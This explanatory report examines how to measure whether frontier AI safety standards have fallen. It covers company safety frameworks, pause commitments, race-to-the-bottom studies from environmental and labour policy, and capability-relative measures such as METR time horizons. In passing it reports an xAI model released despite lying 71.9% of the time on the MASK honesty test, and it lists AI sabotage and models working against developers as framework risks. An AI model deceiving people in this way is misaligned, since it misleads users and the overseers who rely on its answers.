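# Measuring whether AI safety standards have fallen over time

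## What AI safety standards are and what counts as a fall

An AI safety standard is the level of protection that a company or government requires before anyone trains, uses or releases an AI system. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable systems have written standards for themselves, and a few governments have turned parts of those standards into law. Many people now say that competition between these companies is lowering the standards. Testing that claim requires choosing what to measure and a starting date, and either choice can change the answer.

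The standards apply to frontier AI, and sixteen companies agreed on a definition of it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), describes general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A frontier AI developer is a company that builds such models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, a model that counted in 2023 may no longer count in 2026.

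### The documents that hold the standards

A frontier developer usually sets out its standards in a safety framework, a published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and has since compared the ones developers have published. The dangers that appear most often in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

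Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to make a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

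The rule that joins a threshold to a safeguard has the form "if X, then Y". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. If a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with a substantial chance of success, then the developer must meet two conditions. It may release the model only in a form that would reliably keep even a determined user from getting that coaching. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it may not release the model or even keep it. Nobody can test the "if" directly, because that would mean letting volunteers build the weapon, so developers use easier tests, such as questions on biology and chemistry. They can leave a safety margin by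 acting when the results come near the threshold.

A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this promise perhaps the most notable aspect of its first framework. Google DeepMind made a softer commitment in 2024, to put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". By December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. A simple count does not capture how much the wording of these conditions varies. The chipmaker NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", while G42, an Abu Dhabi company, promised to pause whenever it could not reach a required level of security.

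Finally, a system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) includes threat models, test results and the safeguards in place among a card's contents. The card is often the only public record of whether a developer followed its own framework for a particular model.

### How frameworks spread

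Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said a good framework should cover the dangerous abilities that mark the limit, the protections in force, the tests, the response if a model passes the limit too early, and a way for outsiders to check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026).

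The Seoul commitments of May 2024 spread the practice. The sixteen signatories agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to state the thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable". They also agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model at all. Only three of them had detailed policies at the time, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, twelve companies had them.

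Lawmakers then built on the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all require the developers they cover to have a framework and follow it, but let them decide most of its content. A company can therefore lower its standard without any change in the law.

### The claim of decline and the rival view

Gallagher argues at length in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026) that safety standards have fallen. She writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies. She says that any company that pauses loses ground to competitors that carry on, that the pressure to weaken promises grows with the money at stake, and that nothing counters this pressure while companies write the rules and judge their own compliance.

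Her cases differ in kind. She argues that OpenAI evaded its framework in February 2026, when it released a coding model without the full safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, even though it had rated the model High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released one that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not cover a coding model. Anthropic changed the rule itself, dropping its pause commitment in a February 2026 rewrite.

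News coverage makes a broader claim. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) says companies are loosening guardrails "in the race to be first", and Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. On the government side, the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) cites President Trump's repeal of a Biden-era order on AI risks and the end of a requirement that developers share safety test results with the federal government.

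The claim that AI safety standards have fallen differs from the claim that competitors lower them in response to one another, which is usually called a race to the bottom. Gallagher's cases vary in how much they bear on each claim. The OpenAI and xAI episodes show companies falling short of a written standard, or arguably doing so, at one moment. Showing a decline would also require knowing how well the companies followed their rules before.

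The rival view is that frameworks are young policies and that developers are correcting them as they learn. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led Anthropic's revision of its framework, defends this view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that he always thought of the original as a "v1" and that the revision is mainly about design flaws. The main flaw was assuming that a model would cross a visible line between safe and dangerous. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky also argues that a rigid promise about a poorly understood future can commit staff to work that does little for safety.

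The early documents partly support this view. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approaches if they publicly explained why, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a procedure for updates. In its 2023 guidance, METR suggested a clause that would let a developer keep going if reckless rivals would not stop. However, Karnofsky is defending his own work at his own employer. The two sides also agree on more than their tone suggests. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's main justification is that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and Gallagher describes the same pressure. The dispute over that rewrite is mostly about whether the old promise was ever a workable standard.

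### Four things that can fall

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "standard", which people use for at least four things that move separately.

Risk tolerance is the amount of danger that a company or government will accept. Few of them put a number on it. xAI has done so for one hazard: it accepts a model for release if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on biology and chemistry. Most frameworks rely on words such as "acceptable", and a company can change what it means by these words without editing the text.

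The safeguards that a framework or law requires on paper can differ from those a developer applies in practice. Anthropic's rewrite lowered what it had promised on paper for future models, but Williams and Freund found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in use. xAI left its written limit unchanged but released a coding model that exceeded it.

Achieved safety is how well people are actually protected. It depends on the safeguards, but also on how capable the model is and how hard others try to misuse it.

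A hypothetical company, Larch, shows how these can move in different directions. Each year 1,000 people try to get help with a weapon from Larch's model. In year 1 the framework requires refusal training, an output filter and a month of outside testing, but Larch skips the outside testing. 5% of attempts (50) succeed, and each success carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a serious attack. The yearly risk is 50 in 100,000, or 1 in 2,000. In year 2 Larch deletes the outside testing from its framework and adds identity checks without writing them down. Only 2% of attempts (20) succeed. But the new model is far more capable, and each success carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a serious attack, so the yearly risk is 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500.

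| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerated, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| Safeguards required on paper | 3 | 2 | fall |
| Safeguards applied in practice | 2 | 3 | rise |
| Safety achieved, as risk per year | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | fall |

Someone who reads only Larch's framework would correctly report that standards fell, while an engineer at the company would correctly report that they rose. Meanwhile, the risk has quadrupled and now exceeds the company's own limit, which has not changed. For real companies, outsiders can read the paper row and parts of the practice row, but they mostly have to guess at the bottom row.

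### Choices to fix before collecting data

An analyst who settles the terms after seeing the data can get almost any result, so it is best to write them down first.

Any measurement of whether standards have fallen must first specify whose standards it covers, because the answer can depend on which companies are counted. In METR's August 2024 comparison, all three frameworks had capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. In December 2025, nine of twelve frameworks had thresholds and eight had halting conditions. The share with halting conditions fell from 100% to 67%, although all three original companies still had them, because some of the added companies did not. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted. Tracking a fixed group shows whether companies lowered their standards. The industry-wide figure is still useful for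 describing how the typical developer binds itself.

The list of risks needs the same care because it varies between companies and over time. Meta's framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while the third version of Google DeepMind's also covers manipulation and models that work against their developers. When Anthropic rewrote its framework, it added sabotage by AI models and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. An analyst using a list from 2023 would record the removal but miss the addition.

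Whether a standard has fallen also depends on the baseline, which is the date, document or level with which one compares a later value. Suppose a scorer grades six successive versions of a framework at 5, 6, 8, 6, 7 and 6. By the sixth version, the standard has risen by one point since the first but fallen by two since the third. An analyst who uses the highest score in a series as the baseline cannot find a rise, because no later score can exceed it. Chance alone will also produce an apparent fall from a peak. If five early scores are normally distributed around a constant level, the highest is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above that level, so a typical later score will seem to have dropped by that much.

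The opposite mistake is to start before September 2023. No company had published a framework by then, so any later framework counts as progress. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates version 1.0 to September 2023, 2.0 to October 2024 and 2.1 to March 2025, and any of these dates could be the starting point. It is safer to choose a date for a reason outside the data, such as the Seoul summit, or to measure from every plausible date and report the results side by side.

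The end date of a series also matters. A series that stops in March 2026 includes Anthropic's loosening of its standards but not its delay of model training in November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before such training, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

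The definition of a fall should also state what would count against the claim that standards have fallen. For standards on paper, it could be that a fixed group of companies has tightened at least as many provisions as it has loosened since May 2024. If there is a race to the bottom, we would also expect companies to loosen their standards after their rivals do, and seldom tighten them alone. Anthropic's delay in November is one observation against such a race, although the evidence for it so far is the company's own announcement.

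The rival view, that developers are correcting mistakes, should also be tested. If it is right, some corrections should make the rules stricter, and the loosening should not cluster just before an expensive safeguard is due. Anthropic's rewrite does not clearly pass this test, because Karnofsky writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next, far more demanding thresholds within two years.

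## What studies of environmental and labour standards found about measuring decline

Since the 1990s, economists and political scientists have tested whether countries or US states lower their standards for pollution and workers' rights when they compete for companies that can choose where to build. Writers often trace the phrase "race to the bottom" to a 1933 dissent by the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who described states competing to register companies in a race "not of diligence but of laxity".

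Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, splits the race-to-the-bottom claim into two predictions: companies invest more where standards are lower, and governments lower their standards when their rivals do. Most earlier studies tested only the first, which is easier to test, but the second can hold even if the first is false. Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, note that governments may undercut one another simply because politicians believe that lax rules attract investment. The second prediction is also closer to the claim about AI, which is that developers react to each other.

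### Using pollution as a stand-in for rules

One approach is to measure the outcomes that rules are supposed to improve instead of the rules themselves. Wheeler (2001), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, reasoned that if the race-to-the-bottom theory were true, decades of freer investment should have increased pollution both in poor countries, because polluters moved there, and in rich countries, because governments relaxed their rules to keep polluters from leaving. He tested this against levels of airborne dust in China, Mexico and Brazil, the three developing countries that received the most foreign investment in the 1990s, and in five US metropolitan areas.

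Dust levels fell in all four countries. Across more than 50 Chinese cities, the average concentration fell from nearly 500 micrograms per cubic metre in 1987 to a little over 300 in 1995. In Cubatão, a centre of heavy industry in Brazil, fine dust levels fell from 180 micrograms in 1984 to around 80 in 1998. The share of Mexico City's readings above the legal standard rose in the early 1990s and then fell to record lows. Of the five US areas, Los Angeles had the largest fall, 32% between 1988 and 1997.

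Wheeler concluded that these trends strongly contradict the theory. They contradict the prediction that pollution would rise, but they are weak evidence of whether governments weakened their rules, because air can get cleaner for other reasons. Wheeler's own paper describes some of them. Chinese industry moved away from state-owned factories, where controlling pollution cost far more, and newer technology wasted less raw material. Neighbours also forced factories to clean up where regulators were weak or absent.

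Suppose better machines alone would have cut a city's dust level from 500 to 250, but the government relaxed its limits and the level ended at 300. A chart of dust levels would show a 40% improvement even though the standard had fallen. Judging AI safety standards by the number of accidents could hide a decline in the same way.

### Four obstacles to measuring the rules themselves

Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that more data alone will not produce a good measure of strictness. They identify four conceptual obstacles, which they call multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

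Multidimensionality means that rules have many parts, which can change in different directions. Some researchers have used the lead content of petrol as a measure of a country's whole environmental policy, which works only if the rest of the policy changes in step with the lead content. Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini (2020), in *Measuring environmental policy stringency*, tested how much the choice of measure matters by computing thirteen indicators for 19 rich countries between 1995 and 2009. Four of these tracked effort: companies' spending on pollution control, government spending on energy research, the tax rate on energy, and revenue from energy and environmental taxes. France was the only country for which these four gave very similar results.

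Measures of labour rights have the same problem. Janz and Messerschmidt cite earlier researchers who warned that globalisation might improve workers' right to organise without improving their working conditions. A study that used union rights to measure labour standards in general would not detect that difference.

Simultaneity, or reverse causation, occurs when the thing a rule is meant to affect also affects the rule. Imagine two cities whose residents tolerate the same amount of smog. One lies in a valley that traps dirty air, so it imposes tight limits on factories. The other is windy and imposes none. A comparison of their rules would make the first city look more committed to clean air, although both tolerate the same level of harm. It might also show that the city with stricter rules has dirtier air, which would suggest that the rules do not work.

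A state's average spending on pollution control depends partly on its mix of industries, because the same rule costs a steel mill more than a bank. Suppose heavy industry spends 3% of its output on pollution control and services, which make up the rest of the economy, spend 0.5%. If heavy industry shrinks from 60% of the economy to 20%, average spending falls from 2% to 1% without any change in the law. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, corrected for this in US data from 1977 to 1994 and found that the mix of industries explained a large part of the differences between states. In an OECD working paper, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, Brunel and Levinson later proposed a measure based on emissions instead of costs. It predicts a country's emissions from its mix of industries, using world averages for each industry, and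 counts the country as stricter if it emits less than predicted.

Rules are often stricter for new plants than for old ones, so the cost of a rule depends on capital vintage, the age of factories and equipment. *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, a study of US chemical and plastics plants, found higher production costs in heavily regulated areas, particularly for younger plants. A state with mostly old plants can therefore have low compliance costs, and so look lax, for years after it passes a strict law.

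### How the OECD builds its index

The best-known attempt to handle the many parts of environmental policy is the Environmental Policy Stringency index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The index starts from individual policy instruments, such as a carbon tax or a limit on the sulphur in diesel. The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies* defines a stricter instrument as one that puts a higher price on environmental damage. A tax does this openly, while an emission limit does it indirectly, because companies have to pay for equipment to meet it. The index scores each country from 0 to 6, where 6 is the strictest.

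The OECD then combines the instruments into groups and the groups into one number. The first version had 15 instruments in two groups. The market-based group included taxes on carbon dioxide, sulphur oxides, nitrogen oxides and diesel, and guaranteed prices for solar and wind power. The other group included emission limits and government spending on energy research. An update, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (2022), covers 40 countries and 13 instruments from 1990 to 2020 and adds a third group for technology support. The OECD also applied the new structure to all the earlier years, so the change of method does not look like a change in policy.

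A single score still hides changes in its parts that offset each other. If taxes and emission limits count equally, and a government's score rises from 2 to 4 on taxes but falls from 4 to 2 on emission limits, the average stays at 3. Whether standards have fallen depends on which of the two protects people more, and the scorer assumes an answer by setting the weights, perhaps without realising it. Any index of AI laws has the same problem.

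The original paper on the index, *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries*, calls it a simplification and reports that its scores correlated fairly well with surveys of how strict people thought the rules were and with measures based on environmental outcomes. Galeotti and colleagues found that composite indexes and emission-based measures agreed with each other more than either did with measures based on spending. Spending on pollution control was among the most popular measures in early research, but the data have survey errors and poor country coverage.

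### Testing whether rivals react to each other

A good index can show that standards fell, but it cannot show that competition caused the fall. For that, researchers use a test for strategic interaction, which asks whether one government's standard depends on its rivals' standards:

s(i,t) = ρ · Σ w(i,j) · s(j,t) + controls

Here s(i,t) is the standard of country i in year t, and the sum runs over all the other countries j. Each weight w(i,j) is how much attention country i gives country j, and the weights add up to 1. The controls are other influences on the standard, such as income. The number to estimate, ρ, is how far country i's standard moves when the weighted average of the other countries' standards moves by one point.

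For example, suppose a country has two rivals, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The rival with the larger weight lowers its standard by 2 points and the other keeps its standard unchanged, so the weighted average of their standards falls by 1.5 points. If ρ is 0.4, the country lowers its own standard by 0.6 points.

The researcher has to choose the weights before estimating ρ. Davies and Vadlamannati mainly weight by the size of each economy, arguing that governments watch large countries more closely. Olney tries three versions: equal weights, weights based on distance, and weights based on how much mobile US investment each country has. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, look for countries whose firms sell similar products. If the weights emphasize the wrong rivals, the test can miss a real reaction.

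It is also hard to tell which country is reacting to which, since each is a rival to the others. Researchers deal with this by using instruments, which are factors that change a rival's standard without directly affecting the country under study. Olney uses the ruling party's politics and the rate of union membership. If a new Spanish government changes its dismissal law for domestic reasons and France then changes its own, France may well be responding to Spain. The method is less convincing if voters in both countries are moving in the same political direction.

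Trends shared across countries can also look like undercutting. Researchers normally remove these trends by letting the average standard differ freely from year to year, but Olney shows that this invalidates the test. With N countries, equal weights and an overall average of m, the average of country i's rivals is (N·m − s(i,t)) / (N − 1), where s(i,t) is country i's standard in year t. Once m is fixed for each year, the rivals' average falls by 1/(N − 1) for every point that country i's standard rises, even if governments ignore one another. Olney therefore lets the average differ only from decade to decade. A fashion for looser labour laws in the middle of a decade can still look like undercutting, so his result depends heavily on the instruments.

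### What the labour studies found

Olney studied employment protection, meaning the rules on firing workers and hiring temporary ones, in 26 OECD countries from 1985 to 2007. An OECD index combines seventeen such rules on a scale from 0 to 6. The average fell from 2.45 to 2.04 as countries such as Germany and Spain loosened their rules, though others, such as France and New Zealand, tightened theirs. Spain also changed direction within the period. It made dismissals easier in 1994 and cheaper in 1997, then restricted temporary contracts in 2001.

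His results support both predictions. US companies' foreign branches sold less in countries with stricter rules, and the effect was largest for goods shipped back to the United States, which a company can make almost anywhere. Governments also loosened their rules after their rivals did, and this held under all three sets of weights. Some countries lack data for the early years, so part of the fall in the simple average could come from changes in which countries are counted. Olney says the tests for undercutting give similar results when limited to countries with data for the whole period.

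Davies and Vadlamannati studied workers' collective rights, such as the rights to strike and to form unions, in 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They found a positive ρ, meaning that countries' standards moved together. When standards elsewhere fell by one standard deviation, a country lowered its own by 3.8%, a modest effect. Countries whose standards were already low reacted the most. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013), covers 135 countries over 17 years and also finds a positive ρ.

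Mosley and Uno (2007) used a different design and found more mixed results. In *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?*, they used data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002 to test whether workers had fewer rights in countries more open to the world economy, rather than whether countries react to one another. Workers' rights tended to be stronger with more foreign investment but weaker with more trade. A single measure of globalisation that combined the two could have shown almost no effect.

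Economic theory also leaves open whether globalisation raises or lowers labour standards. Im and McLaren (2021) model countries competing for foreign companies and find that either can happen, even though stronger labour rights can only deter companies in their model, which should favour a race to the bottom. They found no strong evidence of an effect in preliminary tests.

### Telling a race down from a race up

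A positive ρ means that standards move in the same direction, which can be upwards. In the earlier example, if the larger rival had raised its standard by 2 points, the same ρ of 0.4 would have led the country to raise its own by 0.6. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest this could happen if workers see better conditions abroad and demand the same at home. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* considers a race to the top in rules for cars and cites research on how export markets can spread environmental standards.

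Davies and Vadlamannati rule out an upward race because both laws and practices worsened over the period they studied. They conclude that the countries were lowering their standards in response to each other. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because something else could have driven the decline while countries also copied some of each other's improvements.

Asymmetric tests examine the direction more closely by estimating two values of ρ, one for when a government is stricter than its rivals and one for when it is more lenient. In a race to the bottom, the first value should be positive, because strict governments loosen their standards towards those of lenient rivals. The second should be close to zero, because lenient governments feel little pressure to tighten theirs. A race to the top should give the reverse.

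Studies of US states have used this approach because the states enforce many federal pollution laws themselves. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the downward pattern in the enforcement of surface-mining rules, with states adjusting to their competitors when their own enforcement was stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 and found clear evidence that states responded to each other, but not in the lopsided way the theory predicts. The political science site Good Authority took his result as a reason to doubt fears of a race to the bottom.

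Konisky's other work suggests that an average can hide differences between states. His doctoral thesis combined enforcement records with a survey of state officials and found that some states weakened their efforts in response to competition while others strengthened them. He also tested, in a conference paper, whether the states most exposed to competition were more likely to react to it. Smaller economies were somewhat more likely to react, but exposed states overall were not.

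The most recent of these studies, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, reverses the 2007 result. It examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and found robust evidence of the asymmetric pattern, which for mining was stronger when a Republican was president. The study covers more than twice as many years as Konisky's first, but it also covers a different set of rules, so the longer series may not fully explain the reversal. Still, sixteen years of data on the US states were not enough to give a lasting answer.

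### Laws on paper and enforcement in practice

The state studies measure enforcement because the federal laws set the same minimum for every state, so comparing only the text of those laws would show no race to the bottom. State laws can matter too. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied laws that forbid a state's environmental agency from going beyond the federal minimum and linked their spread to economic competition between states.

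In labour research, whether a study measures laws or their enforcement can reverse its conclusion. Davies and Vadlamannati used Mosley and Uno's index of 37 kinds of labour violation. Of these, 21 concern missing or restrictive laws, and the rest concern what governments and employers do. The correlation between the two parts was only 0.20, so one explains about 4% of the variation in the other. When the researchers tested the parts separately, they found that countries reacted to each other mainly in their practices rather than their laws. A study of laws alone would have found little sign of the race to the bottom that appeared in enforcement.

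Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that some governments pass worker-friendly laws to look good and then compete for investment by ignoring violations. Olney found governments undercutting each other's laws, but in richer countries and for a different set of rules. The two results are compatible if governments that usually enforce their laws can lower standards only by changing the laws themselves.

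Enforcement data can also mislead. If a country legalises unions, workers may report more violations because they now have someone to complain to. The practice score would then get worse even though conditions had improved. Davies and Vadlamannati raise this possibility and answer that laws and practices both declined in their data. The index also counts each kind of violation at most once a year, so a country that breaks up one strike can score the same as one that breaks up a hundred.

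Compliance can also differ widely under a single law. Wheeler cites a 1995 audit of Indonesian factories in which almost 70% of domestic plants broke the water pollution rules, while around 80% of multinational plants complied fully. If multinationals had opened more plants, average compliance would have risen without any factory changing its behaviour.

### What carries over to AI

The main lesson for AI is to score written standards and actual practice separately. A combined score would hide gaps like the one between xAI's written limit and its coding model, and a gap of that kind changed the result in labour research.

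An analyst should also score each provision before adding up the scores, and publish the parts along with the total. If the scoring guide changes, the analyst should rescore earlier documents too, as in the OECD's update. Spending needs particular caution because a developer may spend more on safety when its models have become more dangerous, just as the city in the valley needs tighter limits than the windy one. The age problem also has a counterpart in AI, since many people may keep using older models without a new safeguard if it applies only to new ones.

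Researchers testing for a race between developers should record which developer changed its standards first, in which direction, and how strict it was compared with its rivals at the time. They need to include cases where a developer tightened its standards and others followed, because without those cases the data can only show a race to the bottom.

Research on AI safety standards also has fewer observations to work with than the older research. Fifty states over sixteen years give up to 800 yearly observations for each type of rule. The twelve AI developers in METR's comparison would give only 36 over three years, even if all of them had published a framework in September 2023. The problem with shared trends is also worse in a small group. With equal weights, each point that one country rises above the average lowers its rivals' average by 0.04 points in a group of 26 countries, compared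 with 0.25 points in a group of five companies.

Shared events are also harder to separate from competition. The Seoul signatories all had the same deadline for publishing a framework, so their standards on paper could rise together and make ρ positive even if no company had reacted to another. The state studies could also draw on decades of government enforcement records, while AI developers mostly judge their own compliance. For now, a dated record of each company's changes and what its rivals had just done is more informative than an estimate of ρ.

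## Choosing between absolute and capability-relative measures

Larch, the hypothetical company described earlier, applied more safeguards in its second year but protected people less well, because its model had become more dangerous. Its record can look like progress on an absolute measure, which covers only the amount of safety work, such as the number of safety staff or days of testing. A capability-relative measure compares that amount with how capable the models are, so it can fall even when the amount of safety work rises.

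### The case for each

Absolute measures are simple, and outsiders can often check them. If a company says it employs 100 safety staff, a journalist can compare the claim with staff profiles and ask former employees. A relative measure also needs an estimate of capability, which has its own errors and is hardest to check for unreleased models. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outsiders mostly cannot tell how convincing that evidence is.

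The argument for capability-relative measures is that stronger models may need stronger safeguards. Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2023 Anthropic's Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. A month spent testing a chatbot's answers would cover much of what the 2023 model could do but little of what the later model could do.

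METR's best guess is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, and a safety team still takes six months to study a model, then by the time it finishes, that model will be about twice as far behind the newest one in capability as it would have been a year earlier.

### What to divide by

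An invented company, Alder, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Between February 2025 and February 2026, its safety staff grow from 50 to 100 and its total staff from 1,000 to 4,000. Its yearly revenue rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the computing power used to train its largest model rises tenfold, and its annual model releases rise from four to five. All the figures are made up except the time horizon in the last row, which rises from about 1 hour to 12 and comes from real models.

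| Alder's safety staff | February 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 50 | 100 | doubles |
| Per 100 employees | 5 | 2.5 | halves |
| Per $1 billion of revenue | 50 | 20 | falls by 60% |
| Per unit of training compute (2025 level = 1) | 50 | 10 | falls by 80% |
| Per model released | 12.5 | 20 | rises by 60% |
| Per hour of METR's 50% time horizon | 50 | 8.3 | falls by 83% |

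The share of a company's staff who work on safety shows how the company sets its priorities. It is a poor guide to protection, because hiring or firing salespeople changes the share even when the number of safety staff stays the same.

Revenue is a reasonable denominator for asking how much safety work a company can afford. It can also stand in for the number of people who use the models, and so for the number who might try to misuse them. But if Alder halved its prices and kept the same customers, its safety staff per dollar of revenue would double without any change in protection. Revenue also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, although someone could still steal them.

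Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, works as a denominator if danger grows in proportion to it. Recent evidence suggests capability can grow faster than compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A ratio based on compute would therefore not account for the extra capability.

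Dividing by the number of releases suits work that a developer repeats for each model, such as testing before release. But a release can be any size. In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis points out, when discussing rankings of models, that a company can hold back one large advance or cut it into a hundred small upgrades. If Alder had split the same year's progress into ten releases instead of five, its staff per release would have fallen from 20 to 10. Counting releases also leaves out internal models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, all better than anything the public had seen.

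### Dividing by the time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon measures capability more directly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock and estimates the time for the rest. It then has the model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

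P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a person, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later. If these had been Alder's best models, its safety staff per hour of horizon would have fallen from 50 to 8.3.

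After the 60-minute figure but before the 12-hour one, METR corrected a statistical error that had made its curves too shallow. The correction, made on 3 March 2026, lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error mainly distorted the results of the weakest and strongest models, so correcting the 60-minute figure would probably change it little.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction. If the later horizon were 6 hours, Alder's ratio would have fallen to a third of its earlier level, and if it were 24 hours, to a twelfth. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 7 hours and 11 minutes, which would put the ratio at a little over a quarter of its earlier level.

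An earlier change to the tasks had an even larger effect on some comparisons. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228. This raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of one version of GPT-4 from 16 to 59, because the estimate for GPT-4 fell while the one for GPT-5 rose. Anyone dividing by the horizon should therefore take both horizon estimates from the same version of the task set.

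The tasks have also become too easy to measure the best models. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable for these tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results from METR's tests of public models. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

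Even an exact time horizon would be a doubtful measure of danger. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of how much safety work a biological risk requires. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, yet either step would cut Alder's staff per hour of time horizon to a tenth.

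Lewis points out an odd consequence of treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes, so that single step would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. A company with a constant safety staff would appear to have cut its effort by 59% between the two versions.

The horizon may also overstate how well models do real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

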